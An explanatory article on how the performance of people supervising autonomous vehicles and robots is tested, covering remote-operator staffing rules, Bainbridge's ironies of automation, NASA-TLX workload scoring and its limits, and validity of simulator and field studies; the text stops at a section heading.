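# How human performance with autonomous systems is tested: simulation, tabletop exercises, rehearsals, field trials, event reviews and workload measurement

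## What has to be known about people who work with autonomous systems?

Autonomous systems are machines that carry out a task, such as driving, flying or running a chemical plant, without a person directing each action. Nearly all of them still depend on a human operator, who may sit in the vehicle or at a desk in another country. The operator sets goals for the machine, such as a destination, monitors it, and intervenes when necessary, for example when it cannot proceed or when it fails and someone must take the controls. This work is called supervisory control. Human performance testing examines how well people do it and under what conditions their performance declines. Researchers, manufacturers and regulators get their evidence from simulators, discussion exercises, rehearsals, field trials, questionnaires and the records of past accidents.

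### One operator, several vehicles

A company that runs driverless taxis may want one remote operator to look after several of them at once. Highways News, in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, mentions efficiency and cost as attractions, and expects the same in driverless buses and delivery vehicles. A regulator has to decide whether to allow this arrangement, and for how many vehicles.

California lets manufacturers decide how many remote assistants, the people who advise a driverless vehicle from a distance, must be available. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced a full revision of its rules on 28 April 2026 in a press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The section on remote assistants sets no ratio of assistants to vehicles, but requires a manufacturer to describe "the process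 for determining how many agents are required to be available". According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, an earlier draft would have had manufacturers assess and state a maximum number of vehicles, apparently for each remote worker.

Published staffing figures only partly show how much work remote staff have. *Advice, not control* (2026), from the robotaxi company Waymo, reports about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per person. The staff answer requests rather than watch the vehicles, so their workload depends on how often requests come and how long each takes. If each vehicle needed help once every two hours, for one minute, 43 vehicles would occupy one person for just over 21 minutes per hour. At three minutes per request, they would require more than 64 minutes of work per hour, which is more than one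 person can do. Companies keep the actual rate of requests to themselves. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report sharply critical of the industry, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American operators of autonomous vehicles how often their remote staff step in, and all seven declined to say.

Even if the regulator had that rate, an average would not show how operators perform at critical moments. The regulator also has to know whether an operator who is busy with one vehicle will notice and understand a fault in another, and how long the response will take. Part of that time is delay in the data link, and the rest is the time the operator needs to take in the scene, decide and act. The companies that gave Markey's office an average delay reported one-way figures from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. The office found no research or federal standard on how much delay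 makes remote assistance dangerous.

The last thing to establish is whether the operator can still do all this after hours in which nothing has happened. The California DMV requires manufacturers to assess the risk of fatigue in remote drivers, who steer and brake from a distance, but its section on remote assistants contains no such requirement. For lighter driverless vehicles, the rules also require, from July 2026, that staff with "situational awareness" of the vehicle answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The clause sets no numerical standard for situational awareness.

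### Who acts, and who may stop the action

What a regulator needs to learn about the operator depends on how person and machine divide control.

In human approval mode, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to confirm it. Examples are a weapon that cannot fire until someone approves the target and a vehicle that stops at a blocked lane and sends a remote assistant a yes-or-no question. The person has to judge a single proposal, usually from the machine's own sensor data, and be willing to refuse it, which is hard when the last two hundred proposals were fine. The machine can also act on a wrong answer. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo vehicle that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant, although Waymo's driving software can reject such advice.

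When an operator supervises a machine with the power to intervene, the machine acts unless the operator stops it. An operator who has dozed off therefore looks the same from the outside as one who agrees. Test drivers in experimental cars have this job. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), they must monitor the road around the vehicle, the response of its steering and brakes, and the behaviour of the driving software. They must also be able to take over at once. The department's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) likens the remote driver to a test driver.

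It is disputed whether anyone can stay ready to take over from an automated system for long. In *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, Frizell and Weir (2024) argue that the standby driver on an ordinary journey is largely a failsafe in name only, because automation tends to fail quickly and in the most complicated situations, when the driver is least able to help. They think a planned handover is far more workable, with the vehicle warning the driver well before it leaves the area it can handle. They doubt that even this would work on a warship, because battle damage can happen without warning. Their argument concerns everyday driving and naval operations. A paid, trained test driver on a limited shift is better placed to take over than either a everyday driver or a naval operator, but only evidence about people can show how much better.

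A system may operate without human intervention because events move too fast for a person to respond. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that if a plant can fail within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. She added that if engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Even when the system runs without intervention, people decide where and in what conditions it may run, maintain it, and deal with the aftermath when it stops.

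A single vehicle may pass through several of these arrangements in one trip. It drives with nobody watching and sends a question when it gets stuck. At Tesla, a remote worker may then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. A permit for "remote operation" therefore covers quite different jobs, and evidence about one does not apply to the others.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote about industrial process control, with examples from the flight deck. In this account, designers who think people are slow and unreliable automate everything they know how to automate. This leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too hard or too unusual to program. In practice, these tasks are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge claimed that automation makes people worse at both.

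Manual control is a physical skill, and its finer parts, such as timing, fade without use. A practised operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a rusty one overshoots and corrects, and then cannot tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own handling. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the effect. An operator in continuous control also keeps a running picture of the process, built from predictions and earlier decisions. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to acquire that picture. An operator called in by an alarm has not had that time, yet has to deal with a process that has already gone wrong, which calls for someone more skilled and less loaded than average.

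Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge, drawing on vigilance research published in 1950, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Alarms can reduce the need for constant attention, but then someone has to notice when the alarm system fails. Automatic control may also mask a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If a company installed the computer because it makes decisions faster and with more information than a person could, the person monitoring it cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

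Operators can stay in practice by taking manual control for a short time in each shift or by training regularly in a simulator. Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has imagined, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies. The better the automation, the less practice operators get on the job. Bainbridge called it perhaps "the final irony" that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

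Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's findings and reports no experiment of its own, and its argument applies more strongly to some jobs than to others. Bainbridge allowed that an operator who deals with frequent alarms gets plenty of experience. A remote assistant who answers questions all day is closer to that operator than to someone who sits alone watching dials, and fading hand skills matter less because the assistant does not steer. Not knowing the situation matters much more, because each request comes from a vehicle the assistant has not been following. Better software may make this problem worse. If the easy requests disappear first and the company responds by assigning more vehicles to each person, the number of requests per shift could stay level while the requests get harder. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012)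 assessed how well designers had dealt with Bainbridge's ironies after three decades, in a society that had come to depend on such systems.

### Workload, awareness, trust and takeover

Workload is the effort, mainly mental, that a person needs to meet the demands of a task. It differs from the number of things to do, since a task that exhausts a novice may be easy for a veteran. Too little workload can be as harmful as too much, because attention drifts. Researchers estimate workload from questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), from bodily signals, or from how well a person handles a second task at the same time.

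Frizell and Weir use the researcher Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a remote operator may see that a car has stopped at a green light, understand that a police officer is holding the traffic, and expect an ambulance to cross. Any of these steps can fail while the others succeed. Frizell and Weir add that awareness exists only in the operator's mind, so a screen that shows all the right data does not guarantee it.

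Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is in the current situation. An operator who accepts everything the system does won't catch its errors, while overriding a sound system loses its benefit. The right level of reliance changes with conditions, since the same car may deserve reliance on a dry motorway and very little in snow.

A takeover is the transfer of control from the machine to a person, whether the machine requests it or the person starts it. Anyone who times a takeover has to define when it ends, because drivers put their hands on the wheel well before they have the vehicle steady, and they may steady it before they understand why the takeover happened.

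### When a test result deserves belief

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether operators can look after eight vehicles as well as they look after four.

The laboratory first has to choose what to measure. The measure needs construct validity, which means that it captures the thing it is named after. If the laboratory counts glances at each screen and reports the count as situation awareness, it has measured only where people looked. Bainbridge described the same problem with an old method of keeping operators alert, which was to make them write a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

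Internal validity is the extent to which a test shows that the tested factor caused the result. If every operator handles four vehicles in the morning and eight in the afternoon, a drop in performance might come from the extra vehicles or from tiredness. Researchers usually deal with this by having half the group work in the reverse order, or by assigning people to four or eight vehicles at random.

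A laboratory study can get both of these right and still reveal little about a real control room. External validity is whether a result holds with other people, equipment and conditions. Participants in an experiment may be students who work for forty minutes and know that a fault is coming, while operators on a night shift get no such warning. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on teams of people and AI systems written with the US Air Force in mind, urges designers and testers to study the context of use, which includes the users, their activities, how work is split between people and machines, and the range of situations that can arise. Its committee also wants tests in conditions at or beyond the limits of what the AI can handle, but found limited guidance on how to run them. Realism conflicts with clean comparison because the conditions that a laboratory holds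 constant vary in real work.

California's mileage rule can produce evidence about a vehicle without producing any about the remote staff who will support it. The California DMV requires most manufacturers to complete 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads with a test driver in the vehicle before it lets them test without one. For heavy trucks, the requirement is 500,000 miles. Tests with a driver on board do not require remote operations, according to the department's 2025 statement of reasons, so a manufacturer could meet the threshold without ever testing how one remote worker serves many cars.

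### Finding problems and supporting approval

Tests of people and machines serve two purposes, and confusing them does harm. One purpose is to find problems while the design can still change, which specialists call formative testing. Five or six operators may be enough. The experimenter can stop the session to ask what someone was thinking, and if one person misreads an alarm in a way that others plausibly might, the designers have a reason to change the alarm. The test produces a list of things to fix.

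An approval test, or summative test, supports the claim that trained operators respond adequately when using the finished system with specific equipment and a specific number of vehicles. The design therefore has to be fixed, the participants have to resemble the real workforce, and the testers have to define failure in writing before they begin. A small test designed to find problems cannot support this claim even if no errors occur, because rare errors may not have appeared. If a test exposes a fault, a new test is needed to show that the repair worked.

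Approving a system is different from certifying a person. The California DMV requires manufacturers to train remote assistants and assess their readiness for each type of request, but an assistant may pass every assessment and still face a shift that no one could manage. Manufacturers must justify the arrangement as a whole in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. In its 2026 statement of reasons, the department acknowledges that no single overarching standard exists for such systems and asks manufacturers to explain how their evidence supports the argument. When describing its safety case, a manufacturer must also explain how it tests its incident response plans. The rules list simulations, dry runs and tabletop exercises as examples.

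Those examples differ in what they can prove. The table compares the main methods by who takes part, how much of the situation is real, and what record each leaves. Workload and awareness measures come first because testers use them in several of the other methods.

| Method | Who takes part | What is real | What testers record | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload and awareness measures | Operators, during or just after a task | Depends on the test around them | Ratings, answers to questions, body signals, second-task scores | How hard was the task, and what did the operator grasp? |
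| Human-in-the-loop test | Operators at a simulated or partly simulated system | The people and their decisions | Actions, response times, errors, eye movements | Can people notice and handle this fault under controlled conditions? |
| Computer model of the operator | No operators; analysts run the model | Nothing, apart from the data behind the model | Predicted times, workload and errors | Which designs or staffing levels deserve a test with people? |
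| Tabletop exercise | Staff and managers who talk through a scenario | Roles, plans and knowledge | Stated decisions, disagreements, gaps in the plan | Does everyone know who decides what? |
| Operational rehearsal | The real staff with their own procedures | Nearly everything except the consequences | Timings, missed steps, breakdowns in communication | Can this organisation carry out the operation as planned? |
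| Instrumented demonstration | Operators with the real system in the field | System, surroundings and some of the risk | Sensor data, machine logs, operator actions | Do person and machine work together outside the laboratory? |
| Event review | Investigators, with witnesses where available | Everything, including the harm | Logs, recordings, incident reports, interviews | What has gone wrong in real use, and how? |

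## How is workload measured, and what do the scores mean?

Workload has no physical unit. *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload* (de Waard and Lewis-Evans, 2014) compares it with lifting. An engineer can state the force needed to raise a box, but how hard the lift is for a given person depends on fitness and training. A mental task doesn't even have a force to state, so testers rely on indirect evidence from ratings, second tasks and bodily signals. These methods often produce different results for the same session, so a workload finding depends partly on the method used.

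### The NASA Task Load Index

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA-TLX. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, a chapter published in 1988, describe the problem they wanted to solve. When people rate "workload" on a single scale, one may think of time pressure and another of how hard they tried, so the same number can stand for different experiences. Hart and Staveland collected ratings of ten factors in 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation, and settled on six scales:

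- **Mental demand:** how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took.
- **Physical demand:** how much pushing, pulling, turning and other bodily activity it took.
- **Temporal demand:** how much time pressure the operator felt.
- **Performance:** how successful the operator thinks they were.
- **Effort:** how hard the operator had to work, mentally and physically, to perform that well.
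- **Frustration:** how insecure, irritated and stressed the operator felt, as opposed to content and relaxed.

After a task, the operator marks a 12-centimetre line for each scale, and the tester converts the mark to a number from 1 to 100. The performance line runs from "good" to "poor", so an operator who did well should give a low number. Hart and Staveland warned that this confuses people who give their ratings aloud, because many expect a high number to mean success.

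The operator then compares the six scales in pairs, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload of this task. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it, from 0 to 5. To get the overall score, the tester multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the products and divides by 15.

Suppose a remote operator has just spent an hour looking after four vehicles and gives these answers:

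| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| **Total** | **300** | **15** | **970** |

The weighted score is 970 divided by 15, or 64.7. Many researchers leave out the weights and take the plain average, known as the raw score, which here is 300 divided by 6, or 50. More than half of the gap between the two scores comes from physical demand. The operator sat at a desk and hardly moved, but the raw score counts physical demand as much as each of the other five scales. Someone who rated physical demand at zero and the other five scales at 100 would get a raw score of only 83.

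An operator's preferences are consistent if, for example, choosing mental demand over time pressure and time pressure over effort also means choosing mental demand over effort. Consistent preferences always produce the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. The top scale therefore gets a third of the total weight whether it mattered far more than the others or only slightly more than the second, and the bottom scale is left out of the score.

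Even "weighted" can refer to two procedures. Hart and Staveland first asked people which factors mattered to them in general, rather than in a specific task. Those personal weights reduced disagreement between raters, but the score was hardly more sensitive to difficulty than a single overall rating, so in their 1988 chapter they recommend weights for the specific task. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, describes the weights as each participant's personal definition of workload, collected at the start of the study.

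NASA's official page for the questionnaire still defines the score as a weighted average. But by 2006 dropping the weights had become the most common modification, and Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, write that researchers in their field rarely carry out the full procedure. Researchers usually justify skipping the weights by saying that they add little. Hart found 29 studies that had compared the raw and weighted scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded that "you can take your pick". People's six ratings tend to rise and fall together, and when they do, almost any set of weights puts the tasks in the same order, so the choice seldom matters much within one experiment. It matters more when comparing scores from different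 experiments, because it can move a score by 15 points, as it does for the remote operator above.

The original evidence for the questionnaire is respectable but narrow. Six men performed 13 laboratory tasks, and their answers on the six scales accounted for 78 to 90 per cent of the variation in their overall workload ratings. As a simulated supervisory control task became harder, performance fell from 700 points to 200 while average workload rose from 47 to 73. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a checklist for research on people and robots, marks down the 1986 manual for reporting no measure of reliability. The 1988 chapter does report one. When people rated the same tasks again four weeks later, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These results support the claim that the six scales capture what people mean by workload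 and that people answer them consistently, but they do not show whether a high score predicts that an operator will miss something.

### Other rating scales

The main rival to Hart and Staveland's method in the 1980s was the Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT). Operators rate time load, mental effort and psychological stress as low, medium or high. Before the test, each person sorts all 27 possible combinations from least to most loaded, and a statistical procedure turns that order into a scale from 1 to 100. Hart and Staveland acknowledged that this gives SWAT a firmer mathematical basis than their own method. They objected that three levels are too coarse, since most tasks fall in the middle, and that the procedure treats the three factors as independent, although people's ratings of them were closely related in every experiment. They also reported that in one tracking experiment,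 a change in difficulty that clearly hurt performance explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in SWAT ratings and 9 per cent of the variation in the weighted score from an earlier version of their own method.

Aviation has an older tradition in which the rater answers a short series of yes-or-no questions before choosing a number. It began with the Cooper-Harper scale, on which test pilots rate how well an aircraft handles. They learn the ten numbers by flying aircraft that engineers can adjust to handle better or worse, so each number goes with a remembered experience. Hart and Staveland admired this training and suggested that workload researchers also give people examples of low and high workload. The Modified Cooper-Harper scale keeps the questions and the ten steps but applies them to mental effort and errors. On the Bedford scale, which also has ten steps, pilots judge how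 much spare capacity they had for additional tasks. This single rating is cruder than six separate scales and does not show where the load came from, but it is close to what a regulator wants to know about someone who may have to deal with a second vehicle.

Operators normally give all these ratings after the task, when much of their memory of it has faded. Hart and Staveland point out that people have direct access only to their most recent experience, and each moment replaces the one before. An operator who had five frantic minutes in a quiet hour may remember the whole hour as quiet. With Instantaneous Self-Assessment, developed for air traffic control, the operator presses one of five buttons every few minutes, from under-used to overloaded. This gives a curve of workload over the session instead of a single number. However, the prompts interrupt the work, and operators are most likely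 to miss one when they are busiest. Missed prompts are therefore some of the best evidence of overload, which a tester loses by treating them as blank data.

### Spare capacity and the second task

A tester can also measure workload without asking for opinions, by giving the person a simple extra task. If a person has a limited amount of attention, the extra task can show how much of it the main job leaves unused.

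Road researchers use a standard version of this called the detection response task, defined in the international standard ISO 17488. Every three to five seconds, the driver sees a small light or feels a brief vibration and presses a switch attached to a finger. The tester records how long each response takes and how many signals the driver misses. If a driver responds in 400 milliseconds on an open road and in 550 while dealing with a message on the dashboard, the message has used up some of the driver's spare attention.

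The method can reveal workload that doesn't show in driving performance. People protect the task they think is important, so they may hold the lane perfectly while their spare capacity shrinks. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, note that responses to the second task may slow down while performance on the main task stays level. They add that time, unlike a rating, has a true zero. A response of 800 milliseconds is therefore twice as long as one of 400, but this doesn't mean the workload has doubled.

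This logic holds only if operators put the main task first. If they concentrate on the button instead, their performance on the main task suffers, and a tester who looks only at response times will miss the load. Something similar happened in *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of robotic arms on a simulated lunar surface. Sixteen people in virtual-reality headsets used an arm to pick up rocks and place them on a platform. In one mode they steered the arm with a joystick throughout. In the other they looked at a rock or a place to put it and pressed a button to confirm, and the robot did the rest. In some trials they also had to press the correct button in response to spoken alerts, such as "oxygen low", which came every 8 to 15 seconds.

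Participants answered the emergency alerts equally fast and accurately in both modes, but the alerts slowed their work with the rocks more when they used the joystick than when they used gaze control. The alert responses alone would suggest equal spare capacity. When participants could put a rock anywhere on the platform, the alerts slowed them by 20 per cent with the joystick and by 7 per cent with gaze control. When they had to hit a small target, the figures were 2.7 and 1.2 per cent. Across all conditions, the alerts lengthened joystick times by about 8 per cent more than gaze times, but this estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 1 to 15 per cent.

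Adding a second task also changes the job. A flashing light competes with the screens a remote operator has to watch, and a spoken alert competes with the radio. Testers can avoid this by timing a duty the operator already has, such as acknowledging routine messages.

### Heart, eyes and brain

Bodily signals are attractive because they can be recorded continuously without questioning the operator, but each also changes for reasons unrelated to mental work.

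The time between heartbeats varies slightly, and this heart rate variability tends to shrink when a person concentrates. It also changes with breathing, posture and movement. An operator who starts talking on the radio breathes differently, so an apparent change in workload may really be an effect of speech. Pupils widen with mental effort but respond far more strongly to light, so a dark video feed on a bright screen can affect them more than a hard decision does. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the brain's electrical rhythms, some of which become stronger or weaker as people work harder. Blinks, a clenched jaw and head movements create electrical signals that can mask these rhythms. Technicians can correct for much of this in a laboratory where participants sit still under constant lighting, but correction is harder on a ship's bridge or in a moving vehicle.

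Even clean physiological recordings can be hard to interpret. Researchers usually read low heart rate variability and strong beta activity, a fast brain rhythm, as signs of high workload, but Matthews, De Winter and Hancock cite simulator studies in which greater demands raised heart rate variability and weakened beta activity. Eye movements can be ambiguous too. In the lunar study, participants shifted their eyes between the important parts of the scene 28 times a minute with gaze control and 50 times with the joystick. The joystick users had to keep checking a moving arm against its target, which may explain the difference. He and colleagues warn that where people look does not by itself show that workload fell.

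### Do the measures agree?

If workload is one thing, ratings, second tasks and bodily signals should give consistent results. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues tested this in *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (2015) with 150 people who supervised a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. The participants looked for threats in some scenarios, for changes in others, and sometimes for both at once. The researchers collected workload ratings and recorded brain activity, heartbeat, eye movements, blood flow in the brain and oxygen levels near its surface. The group was unusually large for a study using such equipment.

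Several measures responded to the difference between scenarios, and each was reliable on its own, but the researchers found no general workload factor behind them. A companion paper, *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber, 2014), reports that each statistical factor they did find grouped measures from only one type of sensor, such as heart or brain sensors. As a partial exception, heart rate variability and oxygen in the frontal brain moved together when the team looked at how much each person changed between easy and hard scenarios, which may reflect effort.

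Measures can all respond to load and still not correlate with each other. For example, a second vehicle might raise everyone's workload rating by about ten points and everyone's heart rate by about five beats a minute. But the people whose ratings rise most may not be the people whose heart rates rise most, and in that case neither measure can show who is overloaded. This is acceptable for a designer comparing two screens across a group, but not for a company that wants a wristband to warn when a particular operator is overloaded. Both papers advise caution about judging individuals.

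Measures can also disagree about which task is hardest. In a simulated nuclear control room, 81 people checked controls, watched gauges for changes and carried out responses. They rated watching the gauges as the hardest task. EEG suggested that it was the easiest, while heartbeat and blood flow suggested that checking the controls was the hardest. A plant that wanted to redesign the most demanding task would choose a different one depending on which measure it used.

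Workload scores are only weakly related to performance, which is the link that matters most to anyone who tests operators. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock collected ten comparisons between NASA-TLX scores and performance on demanding tasks, each with more than a hundred participants. People who reported higher workload performed reliably worse in only four of them, and even the strongest correlation, −0.35, leaves almost nine tenths of the variation unexplained. In a simulation of tired driving with 173 people, workload scores were unrelated to how steadily participants steered or how quickly they responded to a hazard. Ratings on the performance scale, where people judge how well they did, were reliably linked to actual performance in seven of the ten comparisons. People often know that they have done badly even when their workload scores don't reflect it, though the tired drivers did not.

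Workload ratings and performance can be weakly linked for ordinary reasons. Everyone does well on an easy task and badly on an impossible one, however they feel. On tasks in between, some people keep up their performance by trying harder, while others do less. Hart and Staveland observed that operators may hold their workload down by dropping tasks or lowering their standards, so a comfortable score can come from someone who has stopped doing part of the job. They also found that operators who believe they are overloaded start to shed tasks and rush their responses, even if the objective demands are low. That is a good reason to ask operators how they feel, regardless of what their heart rate suggests.

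In a 2006 survey, Hart responded to an older complaint that the six scales overlap too much to be separate measurements, arguing that they correlate because they all measure some aspect of the same underlying thing. This is plausible for six answers that one person gives within a minute, but it does not explain why heart and brain signals do not correlate with the ratings. Even the overlap among the ratings is open to doubt. In *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022) cite earlier statistical work suggesting that the questionnaire may not measure a single thing well. They tried replacing the frustration and performance scales with ratings of emotional demand and of the demand of monitoring one's own performance.

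A more modest defence is that a workload score is useful if it predicts something that matters, such as errors, even if it doesn't represent a quantity inside the operator. An insurer can likewise use postcodes without a theory of why they predict claims. De Winter took this view in 2014, and the 2019 paper calls it operational. It is workable, but testers have to show that the score predicts such outcomes for the job at hand, and the ten comparisons suggest that they can't assume it will. De Waard and Lewis-Evans replied to De Winter in the same year, concluding that self-report is not enough by itself.

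### What an average assumes

*The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) raises a further, mathematical objection, based on an analysis of levels of measurement. The issue is whether equal distances on a rating line represent equal amounts of workload. If they do not, the order of the marks is still meaningful, but an average may not be.

Suppose an operator rates two screens on mental and temporal demand only. The old screen gets 20 and 80, which average 50. The new one gets 52 on both, so the old screen seems slightly easier. Now suppose each point above 50 represents twice as much burden as a point below it. The 80 becomes 110 and each 52 becomes 54. The old screen now averages 65 and the new one 54, so the new screen seems easier, even though the operator's ratings are the same.

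Hart and Staveland acknowledged in 1988 that the intervals on their rating scales might not be equal. They argued that the scores were still usable because they varied little and followed the experimental changes in difficulty. If one design gets lower ratings on every scale, unequal intervals cannot reverse the outcome. But if it gets lower ratings on some scales and higher ratings on others, and the averages differ by a few points, the ranking may be an artefact of the intervals. Researchers can guard against this by publishing all six ratings, which also show a designer whether the workload comes from time pressure or mental demand.

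The questionnaire's format also adds noise to the scores. In Hart and Staveland's own trial, ratings averaged seven points higher on a computer than on paper, although the tasks ranked in the same order. *Design Matters* (2025), a conference paper on the questionnaire's layout, finds that researchers have no standard for how the scales look or whether to round the answers. Taylor's thesis on the same problem, *Tipping the Scales*, adds that there is no standard for reversing scales either.

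### Comparing scores from two studies

The lunar study used workload scores to compare two controls within one experiment. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 16 participants gave gaze control a raw score of 18.3 and the joystick 32.5. The difference is about 14 points, with a margin of error that runs from about 4 to 24, so gaze control very probably did feel easier, though how much easier is uncertain. Average ratings were lower for gaze control on all six scales, which makes the stretching problem less worrying.

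The participants filled in one questionnaire for each mode after finishing all 12 trials. By then they knew which mode was faster, and each answer had to cover easy and hard placements, with and without alerts. The scores therefore do not show whether gaze control still felt easier when precision mattered. In those trials, participants placed 88 per cent of rocks correctly with gaze control, with an average error of 4.1 centimetres, compared with 94 per cent and 2.4 centimetres with the joystick. Choosing gaze control for its lower workload score would have meant less accurate placement.

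Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, asked 24 people to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen, also in virtual reality, using a robot that works like a sheepdog. Participants either steered the robot directly or gave it commands, such as "drive" and "flank left", which it carried out on its own. After each 90-second trial, they rated their workload on a 21-point version of the NASA-TLX. The average rating was 9.7 with commands and 11.9 with direct steering. Participants penned about 20 animals with commands and about 10 with direct steering.

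Here, too, workload ratings did not track performance. When the flock was more likely to scatter, participants penned clearly fewer animals, but their workload ratings did not change significantly. Yadav and colleagues suggest that short, game-like trials may narrow the range of ratings.

Both studies found that people reported less workload when they set goals and left the movement to the robot. Comparing scores between the studies is harder to justify. On a scale of 0 to 100, the swarm scores would be between 43 and 48 with commands and between 54 and 59 with direct steering, depending on whether the original 21-point scale starts at zero or one. Herding the swarm with commands would therefore appear more demanding than steering a robotic arm by hand.

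The herders' and arm operators' workload scores should not be used to judge which job is more demanding. The herders worked against a countdown clock and gave their ratings moments later, while the arm operators had no countdown and rated a whole session in retrospect. People also adjust their ratings to the range of tasks they have just encountered. Hart and Staveland thought it unlikely that anyone has a fixed internal scale of workload, and held that comparisons across different types of task are generally not meaningful. To compare the two jobs, a laboratory would have to give both to the same people, using the same form and the same timing.

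### The search for a red line

Regulators would like a number above which workload is too high. If workload is the ratio of what a task demands to what a person can give, trouble starts as the ratio approaches one, but a questionnaire does not measure that ratio. In 2006 Hart wrote that few researchers had proposed a limit, or "redline", for the NASA-TLX, and that one that worked across different tasks was still a long way off. Hart thought that pooling hundreds of studies might help.

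Grier in 2015 and Hertzum in 2021 have since pooled published scores into reference values, which let testers see whether a result is high or low compared with earlier research. This helps them spot oddities, such as a supposedly easy monitoring job that scores higher than most published tasks. The reference values don't set a safety limit, because a score in the top tenth is unusual only among the tasks researchers happened to study, and a trained controller may handle that much work every day without error. Unless the analyst separates them, the pool also mixes raw and weighted scores, different layouts, and ratings taken at different moments.

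Any fixed limit on workload scores is hard to apply because scores vary widely between people. With the joystick, the lunar participants averaged 32.5, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of almost 18 points. A limit of 50 would be only about one standard deviation above the average, so a few of the sixteen participants would probably have exceeded it, even though the group as a whole did the job well.

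A laboratory can still establish a limit for one job. To find out how many vehicles an operator can look after, it can raise the number step by step from four to eight, plant faults at each step, and record both the workload ratings and the faults that operators miss. Suppose that misses climb sharply between six and seven vehicles, where the average rating passes 60. That gives grounds to treat 60 as a warning sign for these operators, with this equipment and this rating form. The limit is based on missed faults, but ratings are easier to collect on later shifts, when nobody plants faults. The warning level needs checking again whenever the software or the workforce changes.

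### Too little to do

A low workload score may be a warning when the person being scored supervises a reliable machine. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching concerns jobs in which very little happens, and these sometimes produce a high workload even though most people would expect a low one. Hart's survey cites research in which people found an apparently undemanding watching task extremely taxing, because staying alert through boredom takes effort. Two operators on the same quiet shift may therefore give very different scores, with one reporting a heavy load from fighting to stay attentive and the other reporting hardly any after drifting off. A company that looks only for high scores will worry about the first operator, although the second is more dangerous.

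The comparisons that Matthews, De Winter and Hancock collected offer some support for this. In three watching tasks lasting 12 or 36 minutes, with 630 participants in all, people who reported more effort detected signals better. The correlations were modest, between 0.23 and 0.32, and effort had no such link with performance in any of the other tasks. For watching jobs, the effort score is therefore worth examining separately, and a low score is not reassuring.

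The NASA-TLX has no scale for boredom. Its frustration scale covers irritation and stress, so an operator who is half asleep could honestly mark every scale near the bottom. Instantaneous Self-Assessment is better suited to detecting boredom because its lowest button means under-used. A second task is a poor way to measure boredom, since responding to a light every few seconds gives the operator something to do and may relieve the boredom being measured.

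Short trials cannot reveal the problem either. The herding trials lasted 90 seconds, and participants in the lunar study spent roughly one to two and a half minutes on each set of three rocks. Their low scores for the automated modes came from a brief, novel task in which something was always happening. The same operators would be in a different state if they waited hours between a robot's requests. To test for that, a laboratory has to make the quiet period as long as it is in the real job, stage an unannounced fault near the end, and compare the operator's response with one from the first few minutes of the shift.

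## How can a test show whether an operator understands the system and will step in?

An operator can report a comfortable workload without noticing that one of the vehicles has stopped on a level crossing. Testers can find out what operators understand by asking them about the situation, but to find out whether they will act, testers have to stage a failure and watch. Neither result can replace the other, because an operator may understand the problem and respond too late, or press the right button out of habit without understanding the problem. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pools 87 studies, reports only a moderate link between awareness and task performance.

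### Stopping the simulation

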